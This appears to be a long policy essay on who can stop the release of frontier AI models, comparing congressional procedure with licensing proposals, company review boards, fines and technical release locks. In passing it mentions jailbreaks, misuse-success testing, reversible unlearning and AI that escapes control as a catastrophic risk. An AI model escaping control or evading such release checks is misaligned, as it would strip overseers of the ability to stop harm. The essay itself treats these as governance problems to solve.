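The evaluator's right to publish is therefore crucial. Suppose an embedded evaluator at Tamarack confirms on 19 February that 30 in 1,000 attempts at misuse succeed, three times the company's limit. If the evaluator may publish at once, customers, journalists and the state attorney general can read the finding before the launch on 1 March. But if publication requires Tamarack's consent, the chief executive can refuse it and launch anyway.

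Developers can reasonably want some control over publication, since a report on a weak safeguard can show attackers how to bypass it. A contract could let the developer remove technical details within a fixed period, but not change the conclusion or delay its publication until after the launch. The contract could also let the evaluator report a serious concern directly to the board, which would have helped OpenAI's directors learn about the GPT-4 test in India.

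### Deadlines, stop orders and licences

Several groups want a federal law that goes beyond voluntary review. Their proposals differ mainly in what happens while officials are deciding and in who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

The mildest proposal would require testing without making the result binding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which every frontier model would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could launch it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

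Suppose CAISI could finish four thorough evaluations in a month and developers submitted six models. Two would go on sale without a completed test. If the law instead required approval before release, those two would have to wait, so a shortage of testers would delay developers and their customers rather than expose the public to an untested model.

Anthropic's policy framework would let the government stop a model but would not require developers to get permission to launch one. Anthropic published it on 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. The government would have authority to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). These risks include biological weapons, major cyberattacks, AI that escapes control and dangerous automated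 research. Developers would also have to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

Under Anthropic's later draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. The bill sets high thresholds: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have come close to either, so officials who wanted to halt the models responsible would have had to convince a judge that much greater harm was likely.

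The draft would also have changed how the Fable dispute unfolded. R Street notes that Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific national security reason. Under the draft, the department would have had to present its evidence about the jailbreak in court, and Anthropic could have argued that rival models had the same fault. The models would have stayed online in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise.

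*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for the government to vet AI systems before launch, in a mandatory process "that determines whether they are safe to release to the public" (Sexton, 2026). On a plain reading, this is a licence. Sexton acknowledges that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical but says that the capabilities that could cause it already exist, especially in cybersecurity. This helps explain why the burden of proof matters so much to supporters of a licence. If the government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might lose in court because none had happened yet.

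| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Who must prove what | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal framework | The launch goes ahead | Nobody has to prove anything | Completed in August 2026 |
| Compulsory CAISI test with a deadline | The launch goes ahead after the deadline | CAISI reports its findings but cannot block | A proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The launch goes ahead | The government must prove serious danger to a judge | A company's draft |
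| Third Way's vetting | The launch waits | The model must pass a review of its safety | A think tank's memo |

A draft Senate bill would also let the federal government block AI models. This power would amount to a licensing requirement if developers had to wait for a decision from officials before launching, and a veto otherwise. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

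### The case against a federal gate

The White House briefly considered something close to a licence for AI models. In May 2026, according to Encode, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said an executive order might allow future models to be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Encode described a "minor panic" in parts of the industry. In the order he signed a month later, Trump instead rejected "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation.

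The American drug lag shows that this concern is reasonable. Supporters of binding review reply that Americans already accept such delays for products that can do great harm. Amodei likened AI to cars, aircraft and medicines and called for "more serious and binding regulation". The cost of a review depends on its length. At $5 million a week in lost sales, a 30-day review would cost Tamarack about $21 million. A year-long review would cost it $260 million, and a delay that long might ruin a smaller company. If Tamarack could submit the model while still running its own tests, much of the 30 days would cost it nothing.

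The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued for voluntary rather than mandatory vetting, partly because it was unclear what legal authority would let the president require it. That is a good argument against an executive order but not against a law passed by Congress. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, counters that voluntary commitments have already proved unreliable because developers have weakened or allegedly reinterpreted them.

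The shortage of expertise is a harder objection to answer. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies, and that there is no settled science for assessing these models. A licensing agency without enough good testers might approve dangerous models, delay safe ones or copy the developer's conclusions. More funding would help the agency hire, but could not quickly settle how much risk a given test score represents. Supporters can fairly reply that the shortage also weakens voluntary testing, where officials have even less time and no right to demand more evidence.

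Both sides can argue from foreign competition. Opponents worry that delaying American releases would help Chinese developers, whose models are improving rapidly and whose published weights an American review requirement might not cover. But the government cited possible misuse by foreign military intelligence when it tightened its oversight of new models. A short review before release might protect an American lead if it kept a rival from stealing or misusing a model, but it would do nothing about an equally capable model the rival built itself.

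The danger of political misuse is probably the strongest objection to a licence. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The next month, officials pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that they were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. These episodes do not show that Lutnick acted against Fable 5 for political reasons, but they make that possibility harder to dismiss.

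Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that penalties must not depend on "political whims" and wants Congress to give designated agencies clear duties. Clear duties would help, but an agency that can block a company by failing to answer might still do so. Anthropic's draft protects developers better because officials must give a judge their reasons, but it leaves the public exposed while officials prepare their case.

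A law could reduce both problems by requiring a 30-day review before a model's release. Officials who wanted more time would have to explain why to a judge before the 30 days ended. An agency could not then block a release indefinitely by staying silent, and a developer could not release a model before anyone had looked at it.

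## How a release decision differs from a legislative vote

Legislatures have many well-tested ways to delay a bill, but the same rules may not delay the release of an AI model, because the two decisions differ in who makes them, what they produce and who can undo them.

### Many voters or one executive

Each of the 435 House members and 100 senators has one vote, so a check on legislation can be made stricter by requiring a larger majority. For example, overriding a president's veto of an AI bill would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

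A legislature can make a bill harder to pass by requiring a larger majority, but a company can't do the same when its chief executive can approve a release alone. It can make approval harder only by giving other people the power to refuse, and this works only if the executive can't replace them. Party leaders cannot dismiss a senator who votes against them, but a manager can often dismiss an employee who sits on a review panel.

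A board vote resembles a vote in Congress but may be a much weaker check. Suppose a company needs four-fifths of its ten directors to override its safety panel. Any three directors can then block an override, but if the chief executive chose eight of the ten, the rule adds very little protection. Shareholders' votes are also often unequal, as at Anthropic, where the co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. A release gate should therefore specify who appoints the signers and how many must sign.

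### A model works without a signature

A bill that the Senate never passes has no legal force, but a trained model is a set of files that work whether or not anyone has approved them. Microsoft could therefore give Bing users in India access to GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance.

A bill cannot become law without an essential vote, but a developer can release a model without the required review, even though doing so is improper. To make the review equally binding, the developer would have to build the sign-off into its computer systems so that nobody could open the model to new users without it. Otherwise, the requirement relies on people's honesty and on penalties afterwards.

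Congress can repeal a law it regrets, although repeal may not help people the law has already harmed. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not weights that people have already downloaded. Permission for a hosted model could expire after 90 days unless the reviewers renewed it. An expiry date would be useless for published weights, so reviewers need to finish their review before publication.

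### One vote or many small releases

The final vote on a bill happens on a known date, but a model may reach the public through a series of small steps, none of which looks like the release.

Suppose the imaginary developer Tamarack needs a review whenever it gives a model to more than 10,000 new people at once. It could add 9,000 people a week and reach 200,000 in 23 weeks without a review. If the rule counted everyone added since the last review, it would apply in the second week, when the total reached 18,000.

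Access can also widen without any new users. The same 500 employees might first use a model to answer questions, then let it run code, and later leave it working overnight with access to the internet. A trigger based only on the number of users would miss these changes, so it should also cover new tools and longer periods without supervision.

### Public votes and confidential reviews

Congress publishes the text of bills and, for recorded votes, how each member voted. Developers keep most of their release reviews confidential, partly to avoid helping attackers. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a review took place. A developer could publish the date of each decision, who made it, and whether any reviewer objected, while giving the technical evidence only to an independent body.

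Government reviews can be equally hard to follow. In October 2026 the federal testing framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. One government's unpublished rules can weaken another government's review in this way. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but had since dropped the request.

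### What remains after a refusal

When a bill fails, the old law stays in force and the bill's supporters get nothing from the text they wrote. But when reviewers refuse a release, the developer still has the model, and its staff can use it to write software, do research and build the next model.

An unreleased model can still cause harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Refusing a release is a safe default only if the developer also controls what the model can do inside the company.

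### Who enforces the rule

In the Senate, the presiding officer is in the room and can rule on an objection before the vote. A company has no such official, so enforcement falls to its board, a business partner, a regulator or a court. A board can act within hours, but only if someone tells it about the problem. A partner may be too dependent on the company to enforce a contract against it, as OpenAI was with Microsoft. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in a day, but California's suit against OpenAI could last years.

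Senators also check each other, because each can read the bill and has the right to object. A release gate could give a similar right to an embedded evaluator and members of the safety team. An objection might hold the launch for 72 hours while someone outside management ruled on it. The time limit would keep a mistaken objection from causing a long delay.

A pause that no one enforces lasts only as long as the company wants it to. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). The companies gave something up by pausing, which is a good sign, but rivals and the public had no way to hold them to it.

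### What each gate can require

Congress can ask experts what a law will do, but it usually can't see the law's effects before passing it. An AI model exists before its release, so reviewers can attack it, measure the result and demand fixes.

| Requirement | For a bill | For a release |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Identical text in both chambers, with no extraneous provisions in a budget bill | A complete report that names the person responsible |
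| Estimate | The cost to taxpayers, states or businesses | The likelihood and severity of harm |
| Larger majority | 60 senators | Four-fifths of the board, or a second independent sign-off |
| Test results | Rarely possible, except through a pilot scheme | A measured rate of successful misuse |
| Safeguards | Protections in the text, which nobody can fully test in advance | Filters and monitoring that testers have tried to defeat |
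| Staged access | Start dates that the law sets in advance | A small group first, and more users only after good results |
| Technical lock | None | A system that needs two people to open access |

A gate that requires test results should also specify how much testing is enough. Suppose Tamarack's limit is 10 successful misuse attempts in 1,000, but the true rate is 30 in 1,000. If testers make only 50 independent attempts, there is a 22% chance that none succeeds and the model looks safe. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

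Safeguards matter partly because reviewers cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model as cleanly as the Senate can strike a provision from a bill under the Byrd rule. Developers can try "machine unlearning", further training meant to erase an ability. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods suppress harmful abilities in most situations, but that determined users can easily bring them back. Reviewers therefore usually have to require protections around the ability instead.

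Staged access lets reviewers learn from real use. Tamarack might give the model to 1,000 customers for two weeks and then to 20,000 for a month, expanding access after each stage only if the misuse rate stayed below the limit. Congress can phase in a law too, but the next phase normally begins on a fixed date unless Congress acts again.

A technical lock could require two digital signatures before the servers accept any new group of users, one from the executive who wants the launch and one from a reviewer whom that executive does not manage. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which release software quarantines any model that lacks signatures from the lead safety engineer, an oversight board and the chief compliance officer. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes release software for chatbots that look up documents before answering. The software sensibly labels a case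 with no test results "not evaluable" instead of passing it.

Two people should have to agree to widen access, but either should be able to cut it off alone. The engineers who run the servers may be able to disable a lock that enforces this rule, and the lock does not restrict a partner that has its own copy of the model. A signature also does not prove that the reviewer read the test results.

### Bargaining over safeguards

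The take-it-or-leave-it model of Congress also applies to a release decision, with the level of safeguards taking the place of policy. Safeguards range from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest available). The chief executive wants 2 and the safety committee wants 9. The committee sees some benefit in the AI model, so it prefers a release with safeguards at 5 or more to no release.

If the committee can only accept or reject the executive's plan, the executive offers 5. The committee accepts and ends up four points from what it wanted, despite having a veto.

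Now suppose the committee can set conditions. The executive would accept safeguards of up to 8 to release the model, so the committee demands 8 and gets it. Either side can still stop the release, and neither side's preferences have changed, so the committee's three-point gain comes from the right to make the offer.

An executive override reduces that advantage. Suppose the executive can ignore the committee, but would dislike the resulting resignations and bad publicity as much as moving four points from 2. The executive would then accept 6 and override anything stricter.

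| Committee's power | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 2 |
| Accept or reject the executive's plan | 5 |
| Set conditions, with a costly override | 6 |
| Set conditions, with no override | 8 |

With a simple veto, the result depends on how much risk the committee's members will tolerate. If the executive replaces them with people who would accept safeguards at level 3, the offer falls to 3. If the committee sets conditions instead, the result depends on how badly the executive wants the release. If staff already get most of the model's value by using it internally, the executive might accept safeguards only up to 4. Since the committee would refuse anything below 5, the model would stay inside the company with whatever protections the executive chose. Applying the gate to staff use as well would give the executive more reason to compromise.

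Deadlines affect bargaining too. Wiblin lists "must-pass" bills, which Congress can't easily let fail, as one way to pass AI rules. An executive can create similar pressure by announcing a launch date or signing up customers before the review. A committee with a simple veto might then settle for 3 to avoid an embarrassing cancellation. But a committee that can set conditions might gain from the announcement, because the executive needs its approval more urgently.

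Real committees may fall between these types. OpenAI's agreement with California lets the foundation's committee require mitigation measures, which sounds like a power to set conditions.

The model assumes that safeguards can be scored on one scale and that the committee can measure them. If the company's staff overstate the safeguards' strength by two points, the committee may approve safeguards that score 3 while thinking they score 5. The power to set conditions is therefore much less useful without independent tests.

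### How large a fine needs to be

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. At $70 billion a year, or about $133,000 a minute, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would equal about seven and a half minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would equal about eleven days of revenue.

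OpenAI has not confirmed the $70 billion figure, and it now looks too high. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. At that annual rate, OpenAI takes ten and a half minutes to bring in $1 million. The figure for Anthropic is more reliable because it comes from a filing with the US securities regulator. Financial Express reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $1 million every 7.8 minutes.

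These comparisons, which make fines look small, overstate what a company gains from one release, since most of its revenue would arrive anyway. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September but hardly moved after GPT-6.2, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. It is too early to judge GPT-6.2 fully. As Gupta explains in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, it came out on 17 November, and a billing error gave many users a discount at launch.

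If a new model adds 5% to a company's annual revenue of $50 billion, it brings in an extra $2.5 billion a year, and launching it four weeks early brings in about $192 million. A $1 million fine is trivial next to that gain, but a fine of 3% of annual revenue is $1.5 billion, nearly eight times as much.

A fine deters a company only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from skipping the review. Here the European fine would deter if that chance were above about 13%. If half the added revenue went on computing and other costs, the gain would be $96 million and a chance of about 6% would be enough. Such costs can be large. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter.

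Fast growth weakens the European fine, because the EU calculates the maximum from turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If a company's annual revenue triples, a fine of 3% of the previous year's revenue equals less than four days of revenue in the current year.

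A company would find it harder to outgrow a penalty tied to its gain from the release. Tamarack gains $20 million by launching four weeks early. If it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter it. Liability for harm could be far larger. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But executives may discount a disaster they think unlikely, whereas a penalty for skipping the review applies even if nothing goes wrong.

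### "Who Can Say No?"

A recorded vote in Congress automatically produces names, a date and a count. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, ask AI developers for similar information, along with proof that someone can actually stop a system. They want each developer to explain who inside the company can refuse, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer includes:

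- a named person who owns the decision
- the date the arrangement took effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has.

Few of the disclosures so far would pass. Zico Kolter's testimony about the OpenAI foundation's committee included a number but no dates, and OpenAI has not named the person who decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety frameworks can also be vague about who decides. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk and 50% for its release protocol, which did not fully explain who makes the decision.

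Under the proposal, the developer would record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence and who objected. It would publish a summary but give the evidence and the objectors' names only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff could object safely. Reviewers would later judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time rather than whether it turned out well. Executives judged by outcomes might avoid reasonable risks, as surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

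The supervisor would work inside the company, draw pay from a fund shared by several developers and have the power to halt a short list of actions, including large training runs, releases of highly capable models and letting agents operate outside a secure environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not assume that an untested power works. Their example is Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had broad powers and had been concerned for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A developer could test the power with a drill in which the supervisor halts a small release and times how long access takes to end.

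They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose each model takes four months to build and six to review, and there is one review team. Models are ready in months 4, 8 and 12, but the reviews finish in months 10, 16 and 22. The delay grows from six months to eight and then ten. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but the second model would still be ready before the first model's review was finished.

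Anthropic recognises this danger and warns in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The two times are only a warning sign, though, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also ask developers to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step.

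A developer could publish all this without waiting for its rivals or revealing much about the technology, but publication alone would not block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the supervisor would need a contract, and eventually a law, to be able to stop a release, because a company could withdraw from a contract when a stop became too expensive.

The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from juries to stock-market trading halts, but describe them as illustrations rather than proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they disclose this. Their test is still useful because a developer with no working power to stop a release would struggle to pass it honestly.

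### The nine cases compared

The answers below describe the rules in early December 2026, except those for the Deployment Safety Board, which describe what is known about 2022. The answers for Congress concern the Byrd rule.

| Case | What triggers review? | If the reviewer is silent? | Who can say no? | Who can override? | If someone skips the step? | Who can rewrite the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
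| US Congress | A senator's objection to part of a budget bill | The provision stays | The presiding officer, usually on the parliamentarian's advice | 60 senators | The provision can become law | Congress, though a Senate majority can sometimes work around it |
| Drugs and aircraft | A new product or major change | The product waits | The FDA or FAA, which delegates some checks to manufacturers | No one in the company, though it can go to court | Sale or passenger service is unlawful | Congress, and the agencies within the law |
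| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | A capability threshold | Unclear, but the Indian test went ahead | The joint board, if its decisions were binding | Unclear | No known penalty | Probably the two companies |
| OpenAI's internal review | A planned external release or major change in access, and each move between stages | The leadership can proceed | The leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The leadership, though the board can reverse its decision | Internal complaints, and possible state penalties | OpenAI |
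| OpenAI foundation's committee | Releases, and possibly earlier work | Unclear | The committee | Nobody, on paper | California can go to court | The foundation's board, after notifying California |
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports, and significantly more capable public models | The board's or trust's silence rarely delays a launch | Two executives, and sometimes the board and trust | The executives decide in most cases | Internal complaints, and possible state penalties | The board, after consulting the trust |
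| European rules | A model with systemic risk | The launch goes ahead | The developer, then the Commission if it intervenes | A court can overturn the Commission's decision | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU legislators, though developers write their own criteria |
| US state laws | A new frontier model from a large developer | The launch goes ahead | The developer, though a state can sue | The developer, within its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation in California | State legislators, though developers write their own frameworks |
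| US federal and outside review | A developer's request, or an export-control order | The launch goes ahead, unless an order requires a licence | The developer, or the Commerce Department under export law | The developer, unless an order applies | No penalty under the voluntary framework, but possible penalties under export law | The administration, within the law |
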